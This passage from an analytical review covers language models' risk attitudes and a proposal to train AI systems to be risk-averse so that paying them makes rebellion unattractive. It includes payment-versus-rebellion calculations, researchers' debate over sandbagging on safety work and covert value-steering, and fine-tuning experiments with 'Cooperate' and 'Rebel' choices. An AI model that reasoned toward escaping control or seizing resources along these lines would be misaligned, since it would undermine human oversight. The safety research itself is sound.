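| Network without training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, activations for a text description | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

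Training on correct arithmetic clearly helped. Using everyday numbers in the training added little, although only the network trained on them developed strongly human-like distortions. Its activations for probabilities, sums of money and delays followed curves much like those of prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting. Zhu and colleagues conclude that biases in people and language models may come partly from how they process numbers.

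The arithmetic network's reported advantage over prospect theory comes from fitting and testing on the same data. On gambles, the network explained 70.8% of the variation and prospect theory 51.5%. The regression on the network can draw on 960 activation values, while prospect theory has few parameters, so the regression can fit chance patterns much more easily. On held-out data, the network's figure fell to 57.7%. Prospect theory's would probably fall little, so the real advantage is likely closer to 6 points than to 19.

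The results for Llama-3-70B are more relevant to using a chatbot as a test subject. When the researchers asked it to choose between gambles, its answer probabilities explained only 14.2% of the variation in human choices. A regression on its activations for the same text explained 66.2% of the variation in the data it was fitted to. The activations evidently contain much of the information needed to predict people, but the model doesn't use it that way when it answers.

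### Averages that hide the differences between people

Suppose 100 people each answer ten questions, and 70% of all answers go to the safe option. Each person might choose it with 70% probability on every question, or 70 people might always choose it and 30 never. The average is the same, but about three people choose the safe option all ten times in the first case and 70 do in the second. A pension provider estimating how many customers will refuse every risky fund needs to know which case applies.

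Sampling one model repeatedly produces, at best, variation like one person's inconsistency, not like the differences between people. Even this variation can disappear when models reason step by step. Liu, Geng and colleagues tried 1,000 problems at a temperature of 0.7, and the models' answers still never varied.

Such all-or-nothing answers can be poor predictions even when they identify the majority's choice. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a guess of 50% has an error of 0.01. The errors and correlations reported by Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that always guessing 50% would have given a mean squared error of roughly 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the models using step-by-step reasoning.

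Too little variation among simulated people can also mislead a researcher who uses them to plan an experiment. If human valuations of a gamble have a standard deviation of $20 and simulated ones have $5, the real study needs 16 times as many participants as the researcher would estimate from the simulation to reach the same precision. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found its simulated society of language models more homogeneous than human society.

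Personas are meant to restore the missing variety, but they can also exaggerate differences between groups while hiding differences within them. The research that Liu, Yang and Tam cite found that women are more risk-averse than men on average, but many women could still like risk. Llama put only 4% of the women in that category. Centaur did better in one learning task. Its simulated participants used a mix of strategies similar to that of real participants, probably because it was trained on records of individuals rather than descriptions of groups.

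### Experiments the model already knows

A model may match a published experiment because its training text included the results. Suppose half the findings in a test were in the training text, and the model reproduces 95% of those but only 60% of the rest. Its overall score is 77.5%, but the 60% matters more to someone planning a new study, because the results of that study can't be in the training text.

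Memorization can also distort the spread of answers. For instance, a model that has memorized the majority's choice in the Allais problem may take the sure $3,000 every time, although only 80% of people chose it.

Testing a model on new participants doesn't rule out memorization if they answer old questions. Centaur's held-out participants took part in the same experiments as the people in its training data, so it may have learned the usual response to a particular question. One of the sample questions that Binz and colleagues print offers 3 points for sure or an 80% chance of 4 points, which is the first Allais choice with the payoffs divided by 1,000. If Centaur gave the usual human answer to that question, this would be little evidence that it can predict choices between unfamiliar lotteries.

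A better test would use new lotteries and collect the human answers only after the model's training has ended. The researchers would record the model's predictions beforehand, including how many people will always choose the safe option, and then compare the whole range of predicted answers with the human ones.

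## Why an AI system's attitude to risk matters for safety

AI companies could also try to set a model's attitude to risk on purpose. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, because people could then afford to pay such a system not to rebel.

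### The price of preventing a rebellion

Suppose an AI system is misaligned, meaning it has a goal its developers did not intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If it openly pursues this goal, its developers will modify it or shut it down. Its only chance of making many paperclips may be to rebel by escaping human control and seizing resources, and it loses almost nothing if it fails. Thornley and MacAskill propose giving the system something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money on whatever it likes, subject to safety checks. A failed rebellion would end the payments.

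The payment needed to secure an AI system's cooperation depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it all the resources in the universe. If it is risk-neutral, it values that chance as much as a guaranteed half of the resources, so it would cooperate only for a larger share, even if it were certain to be paid. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, the share rises to 0.5/0.51, or about 98%. Such an offer would be ruinous and hard to believe, and a system that received that much might soon be able to seize the rest.

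Ordinary risk aversion reduces the payment an AI would demand, but not by enough. The square-root agent from the first section would accept a quarter of the universe if payment were certain, but would want about 96% if the chance of payment were 51%. Its utility keeps rising with wealth, so a large enough prize always tempts it. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend a utility function with a ceiling.

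### Constant absolute risk aversion

The function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and a sets how risk-averse it is. Utility is 0 at $0 and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. With a = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $500 has a utility of 0.993, so all the wealth in the world beyond the first $500 adds less than 0.01. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, calculate that this agent values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38.

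Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because the agent accepts the same bets however rich it is. If it owns w₀, an outcome that adds x has a utility of 1 − e^(−a·w₀)·e^(−a·x). The factor e^(−a·w₀) is the same for every outcome, so it can't change which lottery has the higher expected utility. Getting richer would therefore not make such a system more willing to gamble on a rebellion. CARA also makes training easier, because developers can work out the right choice between two lotteries without knowing how much the system thinks it owns.

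Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the system with $0 and a successful one brings practically unlimited wealth. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the system cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment x and otherwise gets nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51·(1 − e^(−ax)) > 0.5.

This requires e^(−ax) to be less than 0.01/0.51, which is 1/51, so

x > (ln 51)/a.

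Since ln 51 is about 3.93, the payment must exceed about $393 when a = 0.01. If the system discounts future payments by 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens to thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AI systems may deserve moral consideration. They would also pay each running copy separately, in case the copies don't care about each other's money.

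If the AI is paid with probability p and a rebellion succeeds with probability q, the payment has to exceed (1/a)·ln(p/(p − q)). The table applies this formula to a rebellion with a 50% chance of success.

| Chance of payment | Payment needed with a = 0.01 | Share of everything that a risk-neutral system needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | $70 | 50.5% |
| 75% | $110 | 67% |
| 60% | $179 | 83% |
| 51% | $393 | 98% |
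| 50.1% | $622 | 99.8% |
| 50% or less | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

A risk-averse system's choice between cooperating for payment and rebelling depends almost entirely on whether payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If payment is more likely, a small amount is enough to make the system cooperate.

Paying a much less risk-averse system would still be affordable. With a = 0.000001, the payment has to exceed about $3.93 million, which is equivalent to a wage of roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill expect a day's work by a superintelligent system to be worth far more than that. This system is nearly risk-neutral over small sums. For example, it is indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001.

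Most of the experiments in earlier sections could not distinguish such a system from a risk-neutral one, but the $10 million gamble that Mikaelson and colleagues offered could. With a = 0.000001, the system's certainty equivalent would be 43% below the gamble's expected value, compared with 24% for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Why stronger risk aversion would backfire

Raising a makes rebellion less attractive but petty theft more attractive. Suppose a system can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With a = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.50 and stealing about 0.09. The system prefers stealing once a exceeds about 0.072.

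Even the system with a = 0.01 would steal $71 on the same terms. A larger payment would barely help, because the current payment's utility is already close to the maximum, but making the payment more believable would help. If the system were 99% sure of getting its $394, it would be tempted to steal only if it could take more than $394.

### An odd but consistent preference

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe looks absurd. Rabin uses this kind of behaviour to discredit risk aversion over small sums. With a = 0.01, the system refuses any coin toss that could lose it $70, even if winning would bring unlimited wealth. Thornley and MacAskill grant that this seems unwise, but the system is cheap to pay because it is indifferent to enormous prizes.

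A capable system might reason about its risk aversion and decide to abandon it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so nobody can exploit it with a money pump.

A CARA agent that refuses a bet once will also refuse any number of independent copies of it offered together. It refuses a bet when the average of e^(−ax) over the outcomes is above 1, and for independent bets these averages multiply, so the product is above 1 too. Many other risk-averse agents would refuse a favourable bet once but accept a hundred independent copies, because the total is almost sure to be positive. This difference matters for AI systems because thousands of copies might face similar choices and reason as a group.

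These arguments show that inconsistency would not lead a system to abandon constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), but not that the system would keep it, since a risk-neutral agent satisfies the axioms equally well.

### Getting useful work from a risk-averse system

Thornley and MacAskill want an AI system to be risk-averse only about its own resources, so it could still take the large gambles that investing or research may require. Employers already have to get cautious people to take risks on their behalf. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, so funds design bonuses that reward them for taking risks with the fund's money.

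A simple scheme would pay an AI system with chances of winning a fixed prize. If every $1,000 of profit for the client adds one percentage point to the system's chance of winning $100, the system maximizes its expected utility by maximizing the client's expected profit, whatever its own attitude to risk.

Another worry is that a system will stop making an effort once it has earned a few hundred dollars. Thornley and MacAskill answer that utilities describe preferences between gambles, not motivation. A system that prefers $1,001 to $1,000 will work for the extra dollar if it is indifferent to effort. But with a = 0.01, the 1,001st dollar adds less than 1/20,000 as much utility as the first, so even a slight preference for avoiding effort would outweigh it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training systems to work equally hard at any level of wealth.

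Payment might also make misaligned systems more useful. Without it, they have a reason to do poor work on safety research that would make a rebellion harder. Suppose a task would lower a system's chance of rebelling successfully from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral system would have to be paid almost 2% of the universe to do the task properly, whereas the risk-averse system with a = 0.01 would have to be paid about $2.

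All of this assumes that payments motivate the system. Zhou and Ackerman found that current models did not write better texts when offered prizes they ranked higher, so their choices between sums of money may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a wage.

### Systems that expect to win

No offer will deter a system that thinks its rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as it is to be paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit, but they expect less powerful systems to come first, including earlier versions of the same system during training. A less powerful system can't rule out that an apparent opportunity to rebel is a test. Developers can also build a record of paying what they promise. They could then pay these systems to reveal their goals, find security flaws and help align more powerful successors.

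In online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that risk-averse systems might take deals, or do nothing, until they can take over. Thornley replied that developers could buy a lot of useful work in the meantime. He added that a salary with a present value of $800 gives the system with a = 0.01 a utility of 0.9997, so a system sure of receiving it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%.

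Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, thought the proposal could be a good backup if developers can't pause and misalignment seems very likely in systems with less than roughly an 80% chance of taking over.

Elliot Callender raised a harder case, in which a system gradually steers a culture's values without anyone noticing. Payment deters misbehaviour only if misbehaving puts the payment at risk, so a system that thinks nobody will notice can expect to keep the payment and continue.

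### Whether failed rebellions would be better warnings

Greenblatt also suggested that people might be better off with risk-neutral or risk-seeking systems, because such systems would attempt to rebel even when they were very unlikely to succeed. Each failed attempt would be striking evidence of misalignment and could persuade governments and companies to act before more powerful systems arrive.

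Thornley answered that a system would attempt a rebellion only if it had some chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and that this is a large risk to accept in exchange for a warning. Developers may also mistake an attempt they stop early for an ordinary malfunction.

He proposed a safer way to get evidence. Someone gives the system money, promises that there will be no consequences however it is spent, and instructs the system to donate it to a particular charity. If the system buys paperclips instead, it has revealed its goal. Another reader had worried that rewarding confessions would encourage systems to invent misaligned goals, but here the system receives the money first and reveals its goal by what it buys.

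The test works only if the system believes the promise, and a risk-averse system is harder to convince. Suppose the system with a = 0.01 is sure of future wages worth $394 and receives another $100. It will disobey and buy paperclips only if it thinks the chance of losing the wages as a result is below about 3.4%, whereas a risk-neutral system would accept a chance of up to about 25%.

Greenblatt still expected people to take a failed rebellion much more seriously than evidence from a deal. But he said he would generally prefer risk-averse systems to risk-neutral ones, perhaps keeping some risk-neutral ones for experiments. He thought a more important disagreement was whether risk aversion learned in training would carry over to a real opportunity to rebel. It might instead become a general caution that also makes systems refuse deals.

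### Bribes, threats and catastrophes

Mallen worried that adversaries could manipulate risk-averse systems, since a system that works for small payments might work for anyone. Thornley and MacAskill reply that outsiders will find it hard to make credible offers, because an outsider's message could be a test by the developers and outsiders have no record of paying. If the system assigns a 51% chance to receiving the developers' $394 and at most a 50% chance to receiving an outsider's payment, the outsider can't outbid the developers with any amount.

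This works well against bribes but not against threats, because CARA utility is bounded above but not below. With a = 0.01, an outcome as bad as losing $2,000 starting from $0 has a utility of about −485 million, so even a one-in-100-million chance of it outweighs any possible gain. If the system cares only about money, a bank balance that can't fall below zero limits this problem. But if it also cares about preventing something, such as red paperclips, an outsider who can threaten to cause it has a lot of power over the system.

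For the same reason, a system might rebel to prevent a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill consider a system that faces a 20% chance of an outcome as bad as that $2,000 loss. A successful rebellion would prevent the outcome, and a payment of $394 would let the system soften it. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so it leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of the softened one.

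The softened outcome is only about 1/51 as bad, so cooperating is about as bad as a 9.998% chance of the full catastrophe. The system therefore cooperates, but by a narrow margin. A larger payment would not widen that margin much, but greater confidence in being paid would.

Thornley and MacAskill concede that the problem is worse when the initial risk is tiny. If following an instruction would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 1,000, the system will obey only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay during the catastrophe. They therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximizing human welfare without constraints, and think it fits better with following instructions within set limits.

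### Work that is hard to check

Mallen also argued that paying a system for its work gets work only as good as people can measure. This is a serious problem for safety research, where a plan can look sound and still fail. Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing parts of the work in depth, having another AI system criticize the work, or paying only when people can judge the result.

Delaying payment costs little. Suppose good work would remove any chance of a successful rebellion, and the system sees a 51% chance of being paid in five years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the delay raises the necessary sum from about $393 to about $633. Developers need the system to think that payment for good work is more likely than a successful rebellion and payment for undetected bad work combined. If it sees a 40% chance of a successful rebellion and a further 20% chance of payment for undetected bad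 work, it has to be more than 60% sure of payment for good work.

Mallen considered this the most important conflict between risk aversion and good values, because a system that cares about safety would do good work whether or not anyone checks it. Thornley agreed that developers should aim for such values first, and saw risk aversion as a failsafe for systems that don't acquire them.

### Taking risks for a user

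An AI agent that invests or books travel for someone takes risks with that person's resources. Its own attitude to risk could affect those decisions, although Dhoot and colleagues found that when they trained two models to be risk-averse, the risk aversion carried over only weakly to decisions about money held for another user.

Developers could design such an agent as a proxy, which copies the user's attitude to risk, or as a tool, which has a fixed attitude that tends to produce good results. Suppose a cautious user's agent books a tight flight connection to save $80, and the user catches the flight. The result gives no grounds for complaint, but the user may still object that the agent took a risk they would have refused, and a proxy would not have taken it.

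An AI agent that copies a reckless user's attitude to risk will be reckless too, and other people may bear the losses. Developers could face lawsuits and a loss of trust, and the law on who is liable for an AI agent's actions is unsettled. If an agent takes a risk that neither its user nor its developer intended or could have predicted, it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible. Developers can reduce this problem by telling users in advance which decisions the agent will make and which users will make themselves.

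A proxy also needs to learn the user's attitude to risk. Most experiments on language models ask the model to choose between hypothetical lotteries, but this is probably a poor way to learn a user's attitude. Research suggests that people's actual behaviour is a better guide than their hypothetical choices, and that their general descriptions of their own attitudes are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. Since this information is coarse, assigning each user to one of a few broad risk classes may work better than fitting a separate utility function for each user.

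### Agents that are running out of resources

An agent with no preference for or against risk can still look cautious or reckless because of its situation. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that maximize expected total reward but have to stop when their budget runs out. For such an agent, a loss larger than the remaining budget is no worse than a loss that exactly uses it up.

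In one of their examples, an assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it reaches zero. The table shows the options and how their value changes when the assistant has 10 points left and expects only one more round.

| Answer | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with 10 points and one round left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
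| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With a large budget, the assistant gives the moderate answer. With 10 points and one round left, it gives the very detailed one, because it can't lose more than 10 points. If many rounds remain and the budget is low, it asks for more detail, because it would lose all its later rewards if the conversation ended early.

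The assistant's incentives then conflict with the user's, because the user bears the full loss of 100 points. A heavier penalty doesn't help, since changing −100 to −1,000 still leaves the assistant's loss at 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer instead has to make a safe alternative more rewarding, which here means giving more than 9 points for asking for detail. They tried a related problem on a few language models, but only as an illustration.

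Training an agent to have CARA preferences would not necessarily solve this. Suppose an agent with a = 0.01 has $5 left and one decision to make, between a sure $1 and a coin toss that wins or loses $10. If it had to cover the whole loss, it would take the dollar. If it can lose only its $5, the toss leaves it with $15 or nothing, which has an expected utility of about 0.070. The sure dollar leaves it with $6, which has a utility of about 0.058, so it tosses the coin.

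## Behaviour at tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A model's choices over coin flips for $100 are a poor guide to how it would treat a one-in-a-million chance of a fortune, because distortions of probability that hardly matter at ordinary odds can become huge at extreme ones. At γ = 0.685, the human benchmark for probability weighting, a 10% chance is weighted at less than twice its stated value, but a one-in-a-million chance is weighted at about 78 times its stated value. An agent with this weighting would look only mildly unusual in most experiments but would badly overpay for lottery tickets.

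Enormous stakes cause a separate problem. The least risk-averse system in the previous section, with a = 0.000001, looks risk-neutral over small sums but would not swap a sure $10 million for a 99% chance of all the money in the world.

### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, the player wins 2^k dollars. Half of all games pay $2, a quarter pay $4, an eighth pay $8, and so on. The expected value is

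(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible round adds one dollar to the expected payout, and there is no last round, so the expected payout is infinite. An agent that maximizes expected money should therefore give up everything it owns to play once. If it paid $10,000, it would have about one chance in 8,000 of getting its money back.

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value money by its logarithm. For a player with no other money, the expected utility is then the sum of k·ln 2/2^k over all rounds k, which is 2·ln 2, or ln 4, so the certainty equivalent is $4. A richer player with the same utility function would pay more for a ticket, about $7.80 with $100 in total wealth and about $14.20 with $10,000.

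The game also shows that an expected-value maximizer breaks the continuity axiom once lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. A sure $100 is better than nothing and worse than a free ticket, so continuity requires some mixture of nothing and the ticket to be as good as the $100. But any mixture with a positive chance of the ticket has infinite expected value, and with no chance of the ticket, it is worth nothing.

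A more practical objection is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. A bank with about $1.1 trillion could pay the full prize if the game ended within 40 tosses. If it paid out its $1.1 trillion for any longer game, the expected value would be $41.

### Pascal's mugging and a ceiling on utility

Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility finite for this version of the game, but not for every version. If the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each round then adds one unit of expected utility, and the total is infinite again. For any utility function without an upper limit, the designer of a game can make the total infinite by giving round k a prize with a utility of at least 2^k.

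Pascal's mugging, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007, involves only a single unlikely payoff. A stranger asks for $5 and promises to return tomorrow with $10 quadrillion. If the agent thinks the promise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, its expected value is $10,000, so an agent that maximizes expected money hands over the $5. If the agent hesitates, the stranger can promise a larger sum.

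The agent could reply that larger promises are less believable. This helps only if the probability it assigns to a promise falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows. If each tenfold increase in the payoff halves the probability, the expected value still rises fivefold.

Bounded utility, which never exceeds some ceiling, prevents both problems. If no outcome has a utility above 1, no lottery has an expected utility above 1. The function 1 − e^(−aw) from the previous section has this property. With a = 0.01, the St. Petersburg game has a certainty equivalent of about $7, however rich the agent is. The same agent gives the stranger $5 only if it thinks the chance of being paid is above 4.9%, whatever the stranger promises. With a = 0.000001, the threshold falls to one in 200,000, so a bound gives little practical protection if the ceiling is too high relative to the utility of a few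 dollars.

A ceiling can also lead to bad choices. An agent that applied the same function to lives saved, with a = 0.01 per life, would choose to save 1,000 people for certain over a 99% chance of saving a billion. This is a good reason to limit such a function to a system's own money. A ceiling also doesn't help against a mugger who makes threats of loss like those in the previous section.

### What models bid for the game

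In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Chensong Huang and colleagues gave the St. Petersburg game to 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several small Qwen models. They explained the rules in the prompt, asked for the most the model would pay to play, and told it to answer with only a number. Most models ran without built-in reasoning. Each model gave 10 answers at temperature 0 and 30 at 0.7, and the researchers used its median bid.

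Almost all the bids were finite and most were low. At a temperature of 0, 25 of the 28 models made finite bids, with a median of $20. At 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10. People also tend to bid low. In another version, the models had to calculate the expected value first, but 23 still made finite bids and the medians were again $10 and $20. So a model usually doesn't act on an infinite average, even when it has just calculated one.

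Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways:

- They stopped it after 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if no heads had appeared.
- They gave the player $10,000 and 100 plays, all at the same price.
- They told the player that it had $100, or that it had $10,000.
- They gave the player a job as a sorter of farm products, a nurse or a computer systems manager.

The researchers called a model's answers "computationally rational" if the answers went straight to a limit set by the mathematics of the task or included an infinite bid.

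| Change | Answer at the mathematical limit | Models at temperature 0 | Models at temperature 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tosses at most | $21, the expected value | 25 | 26 |
| 100 plays | $100 a play, all the player can afford | 15 | 13 |
| $100 or $10,000 in wealth | everything the player has | 13 | 13 |
| Three jobs | an infinite bid | 0 | 0 |

The game limited to 20 tosses never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so nobody who wants money should bid more for it. But at a temperature of 0.7, at least half of the models with finite bids offered $10 or less for the original, and nearly all models bid $21 or more for the shorter game. At least 11 models must therefore have bid more for the shorter game than for the original.

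No utility function that rises with money allows this. A player with logarithmic utility and no other money would value the two games within a thousandth of a cent of each other. The models may simply calculate the average when it is finite and otherwise give a number that sounds reasonable. The original game is also famous, so their answers may reflect what people usually bid.

The selection of models makes the shift towards calculation look more general than it is. Huang and colleagues left out 18 models, including versions of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, because those models couldn't calculate the expected value of the original game. Models that can do this are more likely to find the $21.

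The bids for 100 plays are no more cautious. A player who pays $100 per play spends $10,000 and has only a 1% to 2% chance of making a profit. Bidding $100 per play would make sense for an expected-value maximizer, but such an agent would not have bid $10 for a single game.

The other changes are weaker evidence of a fault. To count as human-like, bids had to rise with the income of the job, and only four to six models' bids did. But a player with logarithmic utility and a year's salary in savings would bid less than $3 more with the best-paid job than with the worst-paid one. A model that rounded its bids to $20 would therefore look insensitive to income even though its bids were nearly right. The human-like patterns also come from earlier research, not from people who answered the same prompts.

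At a temperature of 0, starting the question with "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of human-like results from 13 to 27 out of 112, counting each model once for each change to the game. Bids from three Qwen models mostly fell after the models were trained to follow instructions, but the number of human-like results rose at one temperature and fell at the other.

### Offers with a tiny chance of a huge prize

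A bid for the St. Petersburg game depends on both tiny and large probabilities, so it can't show how a model treats the tiny ones. Most other experiments avoid tiny probabilities. Neither Ge and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used lotteries with chances below 10%. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they suggest further work on gambles with a very low chance of an extreme payoff, partly because such gambles matter for safety.

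A direct test could keep an offer's expected value at $10 and its price at $5 while increasing the prize and lowering the probability of winning. The table shows what four agents would do.

| What $5 buys | Maximizes expected money | Logarithmic utility, $50,000 in wealth | Constant absolute risk aversion, a = 0.01 | Ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of $100 | pays | pays | pays | pays |
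| 1 in 1,000 chance of $10,000 | pays | pays | refuses | pays |
| 1 in 1 million chance of $10 million | pays | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 1 in 1 billion chance of $10 billion | pays | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The second and fourth agents make the same choices, although only the second is risk-averse. Telling them that they have $500 million would distinguish them, because the logarithmic agent would then buy the one-in-a-million chance. Raising the price would identify an agent that overweights small probabilities. Such an agent with linear values and γ = 0.685 would pay up to about $780 for the same chance.

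### Training on small gambles

Other researchers have tried to train a model's behaviour at enormous stakes, though at ordinary odds. Developers who want misaligned systems to be cheap to pay can afford to train them only on small sums, but need the trained risk aversion to persist when a system could win almost everything. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of at most $100, aiming for constant absolute risk aversion with a = 0.01.

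Dhoot and colleagues describe three of the training methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce 1,000 worked answers.
- Tie training replaces 300 of these questions with ones where two or three options are exactly equally good.
- Direct preference optimization uses 600 pairs of answers and favours the risk-averse one in each pair over the one that maximizes expected money.

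Zhang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activations while it runs. The test questions offered a choice between a fairly likely, moderate gain, which the researchers labelled "Cooperate", and a less likely but vastly larger one, which they labelled "Rebel". The prompts included an instruction to treat the largest sums as standing for correspondingly large amounts of resources, because responses otherwise tended to include the objection that such sums far exceed the world economy.

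| Method | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
| Tie training | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The learned risk aversion carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. The researchers found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, in Gemma-3-12B and in Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained a reward model to score answers, which is easier than producing good ones. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs.

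The exact rates are uncertain by several points. Another abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, gives 65% for supervised fine-tuning, 67% for tie training and 46% for direct preference optimization. It also reports that activation steering performed poorly on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama.

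The distance of 98 orders of magnitude is less demanding than it sounds, because with a = 0.01, $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995. Every larger prize is worth practically the same, so only the probabilities matter. A medium-stakes question in Dhoot and colleagues' paper shows this. A system with $70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. With either gamble, it loses everything if it doesn't win.

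The second gamble's expected value is almost 50 times higher, but the risk-averse agent takes the first because it has a lower chance of losing everything. A model could make the same choice by picking the lower chance of a loss, without understanding the utility function. That shortcut would fail on a separate set of questions, corresponding to the temptation to steal a small sum, where the safest option is too cautious. A model therefore has to do well on both sets before its score is much evidence of the intended preference.

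Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training does not yet work consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. If a system had a 30% chance of rebelling in each situation, independent of the others, it would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten situations without rebelling. But real failures might cluster in certain kinds of question, which would make them easier to find and correct.

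The learned risk aversion also carried over in part to processor time, lives saved and a user's money. This is welcome for processor time, which a rebellious system could seek as much as money. It is closer to a side effect for lives saved and a user's money, since the aim is to make a system cautious only about its own resources.

### Training a character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the same preference without showing the model any such menu of gambles. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent, which they call constitutions. The statements in them include "I am risk-averse, not timid", and each constitution specifies constant absolute risk aversion with a = 0.01.

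The twelve risk-averse constitutions cover every combination of three choices. Each contains zero, two or four worked examples, describes either what the agent is like or what steps it follows, and either lists utilities for particular sums or leaves them out. Three further constitutions served as controls.

The teacher was a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The student, which had no constitution in its prompt, answered 960 open-ended problems, such as how to divide a research budget, from 16 areas of life. Training then moved the student's probabilities for each piece of text closer to the teacher's. The researchers left two-option menus with numerical probabilities out of these problems so that the test's format would be new to the student.

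They did this with two Gemma models and two Qwen models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. Putting the constitution in the prompt made all four much more risk-averse. After training, the Gemma students roughly matched their teachers without the prompt, but the Qwen students improved much less and soon levelled off. The Gemma models hardly changed during about the first two million tokens of training and then improved sharply, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the effect.

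On all four models, describing what the agent is like worked better than describing steps. Worked examples usually made the results worse, and listing utilities had mixed effects.

The researchers also changed the form of the test in four ways. They hid the decision inside a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget freely. On these tests, the best Qwen students chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the methods of Zhang and colleagues. Without a menu, models trained on menus often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble.

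The methods of Zhang and colleagues did as well as character training or better on the Gemma models, so character training has no general advantage here. Picking the best of twelve students after seeing their scores also inflates the Qwen results, although sampling error alone would add only a few points.

A larger concern is that these four tests reward caution, so a student that was too cautious could pass them. A fifth test used gambles near the point where the intended agent is indifferent and rewarded accepting the favourable ones. The larger Gemma student had learned to avoid risk, but it answered these questions without calculating and was too cautious on every one.

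The one consistent side effect of character training was a stronger preference for immediate over later rewards, which all four models showed on a standard set of questions. Power-seeking changed little, the wish to survive changed in different directions, and scores on a general-knowledge exam stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original.

Some of this impatience may follow from the preference the researchers wanted. With a = 0.01, $1,000 and $1 million have almost the same utility, so an agent that discounts the future by even 1% prefers $1,000 now to $1 million later. If the questions offered large rewards, the students could have looked more impatient without discounting the future more. Dhoot and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

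Real impatience would make some deals more expensive. If payment were delayed by five years, the $393 from the previous section would have to rise to about $3,000 at an annual discount rate of 50%, compared with $633 at 10%. But the benefits of a successful rebellion may also take years to arrive, so impatience could make rebelling less attractive.

### Hypothetical answers and real stakes

None of the models in these experiments could win or lose anything. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose "Rebel" in 98% of questions about astronomical stakes. This doesn't show that it would rebel in reality, because it was choosing between sums of money in a story and mostly picked the option with the higher average payoff. After training, it chose "Cooperate" 70% of the time, which for the same reason is weak evidence about what it would do with real power.

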